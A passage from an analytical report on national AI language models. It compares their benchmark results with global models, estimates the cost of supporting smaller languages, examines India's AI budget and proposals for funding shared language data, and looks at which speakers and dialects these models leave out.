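| Common sense and context | 93.4 | 69.8 |
| Following instructions | 85.0 | 76.6 |
| Understanding emotions | 79.2 | 61.1 |

The gap was narrowest in basic science and widest in common sense and context, where one might expect a Korean model to have an advantage. Several of the Korean models were small, and the test did not include K-EXAONE, A.X K1 or Solar Open. But Google's Gemma 4, also fairly small at 31 billion parameters, was the best at following instructions, ahead of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and every Korean model, including one from LG with 32 billion.

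The government has similarly claimed that the free public chatbot service it plans to launch on 15 December 2026 reaches 90% of the performance of paid foreign services. 东方财富网's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能 实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* (2026), citing the Korean outlet The Elec, reports that models from the participating companies trail the leading foreign models by up to 58 points out of 100 in independent tests. That gap is for the weakest of these models and may not reflect the service as a whole.

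### Models of similar size

Comparing models of similar size gives a better idea of what local training adds. For *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), native speakers used local sources to write 1,064 questions about local culture in 11 languages. The models had to write short answers rather than choose from a list. CroissantLLM, a French-oriented model with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 13.1% on the French questions, compared with 3.6% for Qwen3-1.7B, a general multilingual model of the same size.

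There were only 84 French questions, of which CroissantLLM answered 11 correctly and Qwen3 answered three. Chen and colleagues call the comparison "trend evidence" because the models also differ in design and training. A larger general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, from the French company Mistral, got 22.6%. The best global model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 79.7 in French on a slightly different measure. French training helped a very small model, but a French speaker with access to Gemini would have little reason to use CroissantLLM.

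Large models can also do better in their home language. Doubao 2.0 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, came ninth of 21 models overall but second on the Chinese questions, scoring 55.7 to Gemini's 56.8. On the Thai questions, Doubao scored 30.9 and Gemini 71.0. ByteDance researchers helped build the test, and Gemini graded the answers, including its own. Human reviewers checked a sample of its grades and agreed with 98% of them.

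The closest match between a national model and global ones comes from South Korea. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Upstage Solar Team, 2026) compares Upstage's 250-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a downloadable Chinese model with 284 billion parameters, and with small commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Upstage wrote three of the nine Korean tests itself, so the right-hand column gives the average without them.

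| Model | All nine tests | Six public tests |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 2 | 85.4 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.9 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80.8 | 83.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.6 | 67.9 |

On the public tests, Solar Open 2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini are within a point of each other. Most of Solar's lead over GPT-5.4 mini comes from Upstage's own test of Korean office work, on which Solar scored 86.8 and GPT-5.4 mini 59.4. That test may measure something useful that the public ones don't, but Upstage also trained its model specifically for Korean office work.

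Upstage found a clearer difference in a blind comparison of 835 replies in Korean conversations. Solar's reply won 44.1% of the time and DeepSeek's 26.6%, and the rest were ties. As with HyperCLOVA X, the national model did better in open-ended writing than on exams. More than 80% of Solar's training text was in English, even though the model was built for Korea.

Other developers report similarly narrow results. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives SK Telecom's A.X K1 a score of 80.2 on KMMLU, a set of Korean exam questions, compared with 76.5 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 79.9 for GLM-4.6, both Chinese models. On the professional exams in KMMLU-Pro, A.X K1 trailed both by more than three points. SK Telecom used much less computing power, so matching the Chinese models on some tests is still an achievement. The German model Soofi S averages 85.3 on German tests, against 85.1 for Google's Gemma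 3 with 27 billion parameters, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). Google has since released Gemma 4.

National models may have more to gain in languages that global developers neglect. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes a Hebrew model with 24 billion parameters, built by further pretraining an existing model on a large Hebrew corpus. The paper calls it the strongest downloadable model in Hebrew, but this claim, like the Korean and German figures, comes from developers who chose both the tests and the competing models.

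Which model does better can also depend on the test. *Typhoon-S* (2026) compares a Thai model with Qwen3-8B, a global model of the same size. The Thai model did better on tests originally written in Thai and on local knowledge, while Qwen seemed to do better on several translated tests, probably because it could use what it had learned from English. A Thai student preparing for a local exam would care more about the tests written in Thai, but someone asking about physics or programming might be better off with Qwen.

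Han and colleagues tested Sailor2, a model for 13 Southeast Asian languages, and Babel, which covers 25 widely spoken ones. Both are based on Qwen2.5, and they improved in their target languages but often got worse in others. Averaged over 61 languages, the 8-billion-parameter Sailor2 scored 54.7 at judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 67.2 for the Qwen model it was built from. It did better at recalling facts, scoring 40.3 to Qwen's 36.0.

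The largest Babel model did worse than the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-72B on several knowledge tests. Such losses matter to a country that wants one model for many languages, though they matter little to someone who uses only Thai.

### Cost, privacy and control

Supporters of national models can reply that cost matters as well as accuracy, and that national models may be cheaper to use. Upstage reports that global models' tokenizers use 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens as Solar's for the same Korean text. At the same price per token, Solar would be 17% to 47% cheaper. If its answers are about as good as those of a global model of similar size, that saving benefits Korean users. A small global model may still be cheaper if its supplier charges less per token.

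Another advantage is offline use. A clinic with an unreliable internet connection may get more from a modest model on its own computer than from an excellent one it can't reach. Such a clinic should compare the national model with other models that fit on the same computer, not with GPT-6.1 Sol.

Privacy rules can exclude the strongest global models. If a Korean hospital may not send patient records abroad, it can't use a model that runs only on a foreign company's servers, however good the model's Korean is. But the hospital can download a global model such as Qwen or Gemma and keep the records on its own machines. Privacy is therefore a reason to choose a downloadable model, whether or not it is a national one. A foreign developer can't switch off a downloaded copy, though it can stop releasing improved versions.

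A national developer can also make its model easier to check by publishing how it was built. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model adapted to add Welsh, argues that public institutions need to be able to check a model's behaviour and the origin of its training data. National ownership doesn't guarantee this, since Chae and colleagues found that the developers of most of the national models they studied hadn't disclosed their training data. Some national models have also had weaker safeguards against harmful requests than leading global models.

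The best global model differs from language to language. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test in 91 languages, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average score, but another model beat it in 36 of the languages. Rankings were broadly similar across languages, so a government weighing a national model against a foreign one can reasonably use overall scores to draw up a shortlist, but it should base the final choice on results in its own language.

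In the second round of South Korea's evaluation of its national models, benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, experts' judgments for 35 and users' judgments for 25, according to Seo (2026), in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*. An international index of general ability supplied 25 of the benchmark points. The startup Motif Technologies led that index with 47, ahead of Upstage with 37, SK Telecom with 35 and LG with 31. The government still eliminated Motif and kept the other three, as Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*. The index tests skills such as programming, science and the use of software tools, and a model can do well on all of them without writing good Korean.

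## Who pays for a language

Most of the cost of supporting a language comes before anyone uses the model. Developers have to collect text, train or adapt a model and test the result, whether the language has 100 million speakers or 100,000. A company can spread this cost over far more customers in the larger language. Smaller languages therefore get support only if governments or charities pay for it.

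### When a company will pay

A company gains from adding a language if

N × a × m > F + R

N is the number of speakers, a is the share of them who adopt the service, and m is the margin per user, which is the revenue from a user minus the cost of answering their questions. F is the fixed cost of adding the language. R is the running costs that don't depend on the number of users, such as testing each new version of the model.

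Suppose the fixed cost, F, is $10 million. That comes to $0.10 per speaker for a language with 100 million speakers and $100 per speaker for one with 100,000. If one speaker in ten adopts the service, the fixed cost per user is $1 in the first language and $1,000 in the second. With a margin of $2 per user and running costs of $2 million, the company needs 6 million users to break even, which at that adoption rate requires a language with 60 million speakers.

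Speakers' incomes can matter more than their number. If 30% of speakers adopt the service and each brings in a margin of $20, two million speakers are enough. This may help explain why Occhini and colleagues found that the number of speakers is a poor predictor of how many models a language has. A high tokenization premium lowers the margin by raising the cost of each answer. Bilingual speakers also add little revenue, since a Welsh speaker who would otherwise use the same chatbot in English brings the company nothing extra.

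F is much lower for a company that already has a good multilingual model, since it pays only for the extra text and tests. It can also be fairly low for a small company. The founder of Votee AI, a Hong Kong startup, said that training its Cantonese model cost around $250,000 (Gordon, 2026, *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*). Cantonese has about 80 million speakers, so the training cost about a third of a cent per speaker. For a language with 100,000 speakers, the same sum would be $2.50 per speaker.

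### The computing bill

F consists of data, computing, staff, testing and upkeep. Computing is the easiest part to estimate. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the usual approximation is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each parameter and each token, making a prediction takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

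In July 2026, the Indian company Sarvam AI announced a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models* (2026). If the model is dense, training it took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. A GPU, the type of chip used for training, might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, the run would take about 580,000 GPU-hours, or 24 days on 1,000 GPUs, and would cost about $1.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

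Switzerland's Apertus model offers a check on this estimate. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) reports 6.74 × 10²⁴, which is 7% higher.

The time is harder to predict. The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, or 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each GPU, about a fifth slower than assumed above. That total excludes failures and downtime. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that, with such overheads, a team with a working system would need about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that is nearly $18 million. At the same efficiency, a run of the size Sarvam announced would cost about $2.2 million, almost twice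 the simple estimate.

Training costs far less when a language has little text. Zamir and colleagues adapted a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma to Chichewa with four passes over 433 million tokens. By the same formula and prices, that takes 87 GPU-hours and costs about $170. Even at ten times that figure, training would cost less than a single employee. For a language like Chichewa, nearly all of F goes on finding text, paying people and testing the model.

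### Why programmes cost more than training

The final training run was only part of the cost of developing EKA-1, a 26.3-billion-parameter model from the Indian startup Soket AI. According to ZDNet Korea's *인도도 독자 AI 키운다* (2026), the final run cost $2–3 million, or between 17% and 30% of the $10–12 million total for research and development. Developers also have to pay for experiments with different mixtures of text and for runs that fail.

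The Indian government is giving Soket $21 million in support, of which $17.6 million is computing, $1.8 million is data storage and $1.6 million is cash. The computing share covers 1,536 GPUs for a year, at about $1.31 per GPU-hour. Soket has about 20 employees, so the cash would pay each of them $80,000 for one year and leave nothing for buying text or paying speakers to test the model's answers. Private investors are adding $6 million, which helps cover these costs.

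Good data can take years to gather. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit that advises pregnant women and new mothers, used more than a million real questions and answers to adapt its service, according to the Center for Global Development. Few other organisations have such a collection, and Jacaranda's is proprietary.

Testing is cheaper but needs people with rare skills. *HealMed* had two medical experts check each of 1,000 translated examples. If each check takes ten minutes and the experts earn $30 an hour, the checking costs about $10,000 per language. For many languages, the harder problem is finding two medical experts who speak them.

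Replacing the model every year multiplies the cost. At $10 million a year, a programme costs $50 million over five years, or $500 per speaker for a language with 100,000 speakers. New models also tend to be larger. Soket plans one with 120 billion parameters for early 2027 and one with more than a trillion for later that year. If the trillion-parameter model used the same amount of text as EKA-1 and the same share of its parameters for each token, its final training run would cost 38 times as much, or $76–114 million. Cheaper chips and better methods could lower this considerably. A country could also save money by no longer replacing its model, but the model would then fall further behind the global ones.

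### India's budget

India's programme is one of the largest for which a government has published a budget breakdown. The table shows the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget, taken from *इंडियाएआई मिशन का कार्यान्वयन* (2026), a reply to parliament by the IT ministry, MeitY. One crore is 10 million.

| Purpose | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4,563 | 44.0% |
| Foundation models | 1,971 | 19.0% |
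| Finance for startups | 1,943 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 883 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 200 | 1.9% |
| Overheads | 103 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 0.2% |
| Total | 10,372 | 100% |

At 88 rupees to the dollar, the total is about $1.2 billion, or 84 cents per Indian over five years. The share for datasets is less than two cents per person. Some data collection may also take place under other headings, such as foundation models.

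Actual spending has been much lower. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) puts it at ₹19 crore in 2024–25. The government then cut the next year's budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. If it spends both amounts in full, it will have used less than 18% of the mission's five-year budget after three years.

Researchers and startups can rent GPUs through the IndiaAI Mission for ₹65 an hour, about 74 cents. Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) describes this as nearly a third of the global average price. The subsidy may favour training a model over running it for users. A person familiar with the scheme told Outlook Business, in *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, that the state covers all the computing costs of developing foundation models but only 40% of those for other work, including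 answering users' questions. If that is right, a startup can train a model at almost no cost and then struggle to pay for a free service in Odia. In Soket's case, 60% of the state's support converts into shares in the company.

The largest award went to BharatGen, the consortium led by the university IIT Bombay. It received ₹988 crore ($112 million) for open multilingual models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*. That is about five times the mission's budget for datasets.

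### What the public programmes have produced

By July 2026, five of the 20 model projects India supports had released a model, according to Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*. EKA-1 and Chariot-1 followed in November.

EKA-1 covers India's 22 officially recognised languages and English, according to *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (IANS, 2026). *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (Business Standard, 2026) gives a figure of more than 100, but that includes programming languages. Anyone can download the model, and Soket is aiming it at banks, defence and cybersecurity. *印度政府2700万重金支持 Soket本土AI模型突围* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, reports that in early December Soket was working with organisations in these fields but had no paying customers. Public money means development can start without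 a large market, but Soket still needs customers who can pay, and these are unlikely to include a farmer who speaks only Odia.

The government's launch statement for Chariot-1, as IANS reported it, gave no model size, cost or number of users. *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the largest version has 11 billion parameters and the smallest has 745 million, small enough for a phone. The developers trained three sizes together and report that this was 62% faster than training them separately. Faster training helps if it leads to a useful model for cheap phones, but a launch can't show whether anyone will use it.

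Pakistan's announcement had even less detail. According to Faisal (2026), in *Pakistan Says It Has Built Its Own AI Model*, a yearbook from the country's IT ministry mentions a domestic language model but omits its name, its size, the languages it covers and whether developers trained it from scratch. The cost per speaker is impossible to judge without knowing the languages.

Switzerland has published far more about its funding. The Swiss AI Initiative, which built Apertus, began in December 2023 with more than 10 million GPU-hours, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. At $2 per GPU-hour, that computing time is worth about $20 million. The ETH Domain, a group of federal universities and research institutes, added CHF 20 million. These resources also support other research, so their total is not the cost of Apertus alone.

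Apertus trained on text in 1,811 languages, though its fine-tuning covered only 149. The team has released the finished model, the training code and the scripts for rebuilding the training data, so other developers can reuse much more of it than of EKA-1. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) names some users. The canton of Ticino translates confidential documents with it, and Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to prepare local political news and search parliamentary transcripts. These uses are helpful but small-scale, and they serve people whose languages global models already handle well.

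Countries can also share the cost. Singapore's SEA-LION covers 11 languages used in Southeast Asia, according to Madhyamam's *Governments bet big on sovereign AI but experts warn of costly missteps*, and institutions from several Latin American countries are building Latam-GPT together. Countries still have to pay separately for text and tests in each language, so sharing saves much less for Guarani than for Spanish.

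Some of the largest sums go to languages that companies already serve. Canada announced in October 2026 that it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in the AI company Cohere, ZDNet Korea reports. That is about as much as India's entire five-year AI budget. Germany is funding Soofi, a project to build a model with 100 billion parameters. Companies don't need government money to support English, French or German, so these investments must be justified by other benefits, such as control over the technology or a domestic AI industry.

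### Language data as a public good

The Center for Global Development starts from the fact that many developers can use the same language data without using it up. Economists call such goods nonrival. For example, a recording of a Kinyarwanda speaker describing an illness can help train both a local clinic's model and a global one.

This also discourages companies from paying for data. Suppose a collection of recordings costs $1 million and would be worth $300,000 to each of six developers. It is worth $1.8 million in total, but no developer will pay for it alone. Each would prefer that another developer buy it and share it, which economists call free-riding. A developer that did buy it alone would have reason to keep it from competitors, and speakers would then get better answers from only one model. A public funder that pays the $1 million and gives all six developers access creates a net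 gain of $800,000.

The Center for Global Development proposes a market to organise such funding. Governments, charities and AI companies would put money into a central fund, which would pay people for data once other speakers had checked it. The proposal is based on the advance market commitment, in which donors promise to buy a product before it exists. Donors used one to bring a pneumococcal vaccine to millions of children in poorer countries. The fund would pay more for data that brings useful services to more people, and developers might have to share their users' queries in return for access.

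This gives contributors a better incentive than counting words or hours of audio. A fund that pays by the hour would get many recordings of young men in cities, who are easy to reach, but a recording of an elderly woman talking about her crops over a bad phone line may be far more useful to an agricultural service.

### Problems with the market

The Center for Global Development says it has no complete design. One difficulty is measuring how much a contribution improved a service. A developer could train the model twice, with and without the contribution, but repeating a $2 million run for every contributor would be far too expensive. Testing on a small model is much cheaper, since training a 1-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about four GPU-hours and costs around $8. But what helps a small model may not help a large one. The value of a contribution also depends on what the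 fund already has, so the first 1,000 farming conversations in a language are worth more than the next 1,000.

Paying by use would bring back the problem the market is meant to solve. Suppose the fund pays $0.10 for each person who starts using a service because of new data, and one speaker in ten does so. Data for a language with 100 million speakers earns $1 million, and data for a language with 100,000 speakers earns $1,000. If a useful collection costs $50,000, nobody will make one for the smaller language. The fund could raise the rate there to $5 per user, but it would then be deciding how much each language deserves, which is a political choice. The Center for Global Development itself recommends putting data for large groups first.

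Contributions would also be hard to check in small languages. People could agree to approve each other's bad recordings, so under the proposal several reviewers from similar but distant communities would check each one. This could work for Swahili. In a language with a few hundred speakers, the reviewers probably know the contributor, and there may be no distant community. Reviewers would also have to spot text that contributors generated with a chatbot. That is easy when models write the language badly and gets harder as they improve.

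The vaccine precedent applies only in part. Donors could specify what a vaccine had to do and test it before they paid. Language data has no such standard, and its effect appears months later, after someone has trained a model on it. Contributors with low incomes can't wait that long, so the fund would probably have to pay most of the money once reviewers approved the data and add a smaller bonus if the data was later used.

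Sharing users' questions raises a different conflict, because companies treat these questions as a commercial advantage and many contain private information. If the fund requires companies to share them, some will refuse and their models won't improve. If it requires nothing, companies can take the data and give nothing back. Some communities also object to open data for reasons other than payment.

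These problems make an automatic market unlikely in the near future. A simpler fund could start now by paying local organisations fixed grants to collect and check data in chosen languages, but the grants would not reward them for finding the most useful data.

### A national model or shared data

Governments currently put far more into computing and models than into data. *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, counts 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries. Of the 41 new projects in the first half of 2026, 80% were for infrastructure such as data centres and 5% were for data. Among model projects that disclose what they started from, most adapt a foreign model, and three-fifths of those foreign models are American.

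Shared data stays useful for much longer than a national model. A developer has to replace a model after a year or two, but can use a good collection of Chichewa conversations to train its successor. Competing developers can use it too, so speakers benefit whichever model turns out best. Tests are also cheap. $10 million would pay for 1,000 checks as thorough as HealMed's, at $10,000 each. A ministry can use a good public test to decide which model to buy, and developers can use it to find where theirs fails.

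Supporters of national models can answer that data is of no use until someone trains a model on it. No government can make an American company include Fon in its next model, and the company may have little reason to. Foreign companies can also use shared data for free in products that they then sell back to the country. Building a model also trains local engineers and gives a government an alternative if a supplier withdraws.

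India's experience supports part of this answer. AIKosh, the government's platform for sharing AI resources, had 7,541 datasets by February 2026, but it had recorded only 26,000 downloads by the end of 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau. Even if all of those downloads were datasets rather than models, that is fewer than four per dataset. The datasets cover 20 sectors, so many of them have nothing to do with language. Still, putting data online is clearly not enough. The budget also has to pay for people to check the data, describe it and help developers use it.

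The need for control is a weaker argument for training a model from scratch, since a government can also download a foreign model and run it itself. CNAS reports that Ticino's version of Apertus, which the canton fine-tuned to translate confidential documents, does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. But CNAS doesn't mention any similar fine-tuning of Llama Scout, so the advantage may come from the canton's own translations, which could have improved a foreign model as well.

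Public money can also pay for access to existing models. At $5 per person per year, $10 million would give two million people a service for one year, but the benefit would end when the funding did. This makes sense for Hindi speakers, because the best global models already answer well in Hindi and the main obstacle may be the price. For Fon speakers, the same service would give poor answers. They first need text and tests, and then someone to adapt a model.

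For a language with little text, a first $10 million should go mostly to data, tests and the modest cost of adapting an existing model. A country whose language already has plenty of text has a stronger case for building its own model, if it wants the skills and independence enough to keep paying for new versions.

Governments can do some of both. India could move a tenth of its computing budget to datasets, which would more than triple the dataset budget and leave about ₹4,100 crore for computing. It could also require the developers of every model it funds to release the model's tests and any training data they can legally share. EKA-1's public release lets others run and adapt the model, but developers of other models would gain more from the Indian-language text used to train it.

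## Which languages and speakers national models leave out

India's best-known national models cover at most the 22 languages the constitution recognises, out of about 456 that Occhini and colleagues count. The number of people this leaves out varies by state and depends on what counts as Hindi.

### Two ways to count coverage in India

Sarvam AI trained its Sarvam-105B model entirely in India, using computing power from the government's IndiaAI Mission, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. Sarvam AI says a large part of the training went to the ten most-spoken Indian languages, in addition to English.

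India's 2011 census recorded each person's mother tongue, defined as the language their mother spoke to them in childhood. The table uses the results published in *Language* (2018) by the Office of the Registrar General, India.

| Measure | Ten largest languages | 22 recognised languages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of India's 456 languages | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| Share of people, by mother tongue | 89.3% | 96.7% |
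| People left out | 130 million | 40 million |
| Share of people, counting only "Hindi" itself as Hindi | 72.3% | 79.7% |

The last row matters because the census groups many mother tongues under "Hindi". People gave 19,569 names for their mother tongues, which officials sorted into 121 languages. Of the 528 million people counted under Hindi, only 322 million had named Hindi. The rest included 51 million who named Bhojpuri, 26 million who named Rajasthani and 16 million who named Chhattisgarhi. Many of them also know standard Hindi, so 72% is probably too low. But 89% is right only if a model trained on standard Hindi serves Bhojpuri speakers as well as it serves standard Hindi speakers.

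Recognition depends on more than the number of speakers. Officials counted Maithili under Hindi until it gained recognition as a separate language. It has 14 million speakers, about a quarter as many as Bhojpuri, which officials still count under Hindi. Bhili is unrecognised, although its 10 million speakers are seven times as many as those of Bodo, which is recognised. Sanskrit is also recognised, although it is the mother tongue of fewer than 25,000 people.

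National averages also hide large differences between states. The next table gives the share of people whose mother tongue is covered.

| State | Population (millions) | Ten largest languages | 22 recognised languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | 199.8 | 99.7% | 99.98% |
| Assam | 31.2 | 37% | 93% |
| Jammu and Kashmir | 12.5 | 22% | 97% |
| Meghalaya | 3.0 | 11% | 15% |
| Manipur | 2.9 | 2% | 58% |
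| Nagaland | 2.0 | 8% | 12% |

If the central government moved applications for a benefit to an assistant that worked well in only India's ten largest languages, almost everyone in Uttar Pradesh could apply in their mother tongue, at least as the census defines it. Most people in Assam would have to use a second language or ask someone for help. The assistant would narrow the gap between Hindi and English speakers and create a new one between Hindi and Assamese speakers.

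Extending the assistant to all 22 languages would solve most of the problem in Assam but little of it in Nagaland. The north-eastern states have the highest shares of people whose language is not among the 22, but more of these people live in central and western India. Madhya Pradesh and Maharashtra together have 10.4 million of them, compared with 6.2 million in Nagaland, Mizoram, Meghalaya and Arunachal Pradesh. A programme based only on states' percentages would miss many speakers of Bhili and Gondi.

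A language on a model's list may also get only partial support. Sarvam AI claims on the download page for its 105B model that the model has state-of-the-art performance for its size in all 22 languages. The company's separate translation model handles paragraphs in all 22 but long documents in 15, according to Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*. Its voice service for businesses covers 11, the Press Information Bureau reports. Buyers can't easily compare Indian models because the main developers don't use a common test of Indian languages, as *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

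The official list also influences foreign developers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes 2.83 trillion tokens of training text translated from English into 22 Indian languages, the same number as the official list. A language without official recognition can therefore miss out on both national and global investment.

### Widely used languages that are nearly absent online

*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) scores 7,613 languages worldwide on vitality and digitality to find those that are stronger in daily life than online. Vitality combines the number of first-language speakers with a scale of how well the language is passed on to children and supported by institutions. Digitality combines the language's presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, language archives, and Hugging Face datasets and models. Subtracting vitality from digitality gives a representation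 score, which is negative for the languages the paper sought.

| Group | Vitality | Digitality | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | High | High | 33% |
| Digital Echoes | Low | High | 6% |
| Fading Voices | Low | Low | 36% |
| Invisible Giants | High | Low | 27% |

About 2,000 languages, known as the "Invisible Giants", thrive in daily life but are almost absent online. Khanna and Li illustrate the mismatch by comparing Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but a small online presence, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a large one.

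The 27% figure is less reliable than it looks. The four shares add up to 102%, which is too much for rounding alone to explain. Khanna and Li also say they split the languages at the median of each score. No more than half of the languages can be above the median for vitality, but the two high-vitality groups, Strongholds and Invisible Giants, make up 60%. Khanna and Li must have used a different cutoff for vitality, and moving it would change the number of Invisible Giants.

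The name is also misleading for many of these languages, because a language with few speakers can score high on vitality if children still learn it. The 2,191 languages in the lowest class of Joshi and colleagues' scheme average fewer than half a million speakers each, so it is unlikely that 2,000 neglected languages have millions each. The finding that many healthy languages have very little text online doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

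### Colonial history, market size and official status

Khanna and Li attribute the pattern to colonialism. European languages tend to have more online presence than their vitality would predict, and many African and Asian languages have less. If online presence simply followed the number of speakers, they argue, the languages would lie close to a diagonal line on a chart of the two scores. In their account, colonial governments ranked local languages below European ones, and engineers later designed keyboards, search engines and Wikipedia's rules mainly around Western languages.

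Market size is a simpler explanation, since companies build for people who can pay. The missing diagonal in Khanna and Li's data rules out speaker numbers alone as the explanation, but they didn't test the effect of income. Income can't explain everything, because Javanese has over 200 times as many speakers as Icelandic. Icelanders would have to earn over 200 times as much per person as Javanese speakers for the two markets to be equal.

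Occhini and colleagues found that a combined measure of income, education and internet access predicted the number of AI models for a language about as strongly as a measure of its existing data did. But this doesn't separate income from colonial history as an explanation, because colonial rule may be one reason some countries are poorer today.

Some cases fit neither explanation well. Wu Chinese has about 80 million speakers, many of them in and around wealthy Shanghai, but only ten models. Latin has unusually many models but no native speakers to sell to. Official and institutional support explains these cases better, since China promotes Mandarin and universities teach Latin. This explanation also fits the relatively good coverage of the Saami languages.

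Official status can be a colonial legacy. Dutch is still an official language on the Caribbean island of Curaçao, although just under 10% of the population speaks it daily. Colonial history can also increase the data available in a language. In one of Occhini and colleagues' analyses, the strongest predictor was whether a language had a Bible translation, and missionaries produced many of these translations.

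A fairer test would compare languages with similar numbers of speakers, incomes and official status, some from former colonies and some from elsewhere. Until someone does this, official support is the explanation with the most evidence for differences between languages within a country, and colonial history is a plausible reason why only some languages got that support.

### What the EQUATE index would change

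Occhini and colleagues also built an index, EQUATE, to help governments and funders choose languages. It scores 6,003 languages on how ready their communities are for language technology, using 29 features in three groups:

- AI resources, such as web text, recordings and keyboards.
- Social and economic conditions, such as education, income and the distance to a university.
- Digital infrastructure, such as home internet access and connection speed.

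Most features are converted to a scale from 0.01 to 1. The index then takes a weighted geometric mean within each group, with weights based on two surveys of experts, and combines the three results:

readiness = (A × E × D)^(1/3) × penalties

A, E and D are the scores for AI resources, social and economic conditions, and digital infrastructure. The penalties lower the score if a yes-or-no feature is missing. Because the scores are multiplied, strength in one group can't fully make up for weakness in another. Without penalties, a language with 0.5 in every group scores 0.5. One with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 has the same ordinary average but scores only 0.36.

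Funding guided by the index would shift towards languages that have the foundations for AI tools but few tools. Occhini and colleagues found 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that seem ready but have fewer than three models or other language technologies. Morocco, for example, has a good case for investing in Darija, the form of Arabic that over 90% of its people speak, instead of relying on tools for Modern Standard Arabic. Where infrastructure is the lowest of the three scores, a government might pay for internet connections before a model.

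The ranking measures readiness rather than need, so a ministry that followed it in order would start with communities that have better schools and connections and might never reach the poorest. A high score also doesn't show that speakers want the technology, as Occhini and colleagues acknowledge.

The scores can also be wrong for minorities, because much of the economic data describes a region or country rather than the speakers of one language. A poor hill community in a province with a rich city may look better prepared than it is. The weights reflect the views of a narrow group of experts, since 40 of the 48 who responded to the surveys worked for institutions in Europe or North America.

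EQUATE would therefore be better for drawing up a shortlist than for dividing a budget. It would still improve on speaker numbers alone, since it shows whether a community is short of text, money or connections.

### Speakers missed in a covered language

Developers usually start with the standard written form of a language, which can exclude people who speak a regional variety. Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models* (2026) reports on new Indian speech models meant to support regional dialects and accents. It gives no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how well the models transcribe people with strong accents.

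People also write their languages in ways that a model's training data may not cover. Many Indians type Hindi or Tamil in Latin letters, or mix Hindi and English (Hinglish). The translated text in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* includes Latin-letter versions for only 12 of its 22 languages. Speakers of the other ten who type in Latin letters on their phones may get worse answers than the language list suggests.

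A text model is of little use to someone who speaks a language but can't read it. Voice input and spoken answers remove this barrier, but speech services can cover fewer languages than text models, as with Sarvam's products. Voice systems must also recognise local speech, so a dialect speaker who can't read may have trouble with both text and voice. Mistakes in a transcript are especially hard to catch for someone who can't read it.

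Offline models help people without an internet connection only if they have a suitable phone or computer. Those who don't have one won't benefit from added languages until they can get a device or reach the service by an ordinary phone call.

### Four languages in one conversation

*Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) studied how multilingual people talk to a chatbot. The 42 participants were students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole, called Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba. Each student had two five-minute conversations, one about university and one about local food and culture. The chatbot opened in English, told students they could use any language and then replied in the language of their latest message.

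Of the students, 74% named the Creole as their main language with family and 83% with friends, while 60% named Dutch for university. For AI, 67% named English, which was not the most common answer for any other setting.

They mostly used English in the experiment as well. The combined share of Creole and Spanish messages rose from 15% in the university conversation to 24% in the cultural one, but this increase wasn't statistically significant. It was significant among the 18 students who used GPT-5.5, whose share rose from 3% to 22%. Among the 24 who used Llama 4 Maverick, the share stayed at about 24%. Since the researchers didn't assign the models at random, the difference may come from the students rather than the models.

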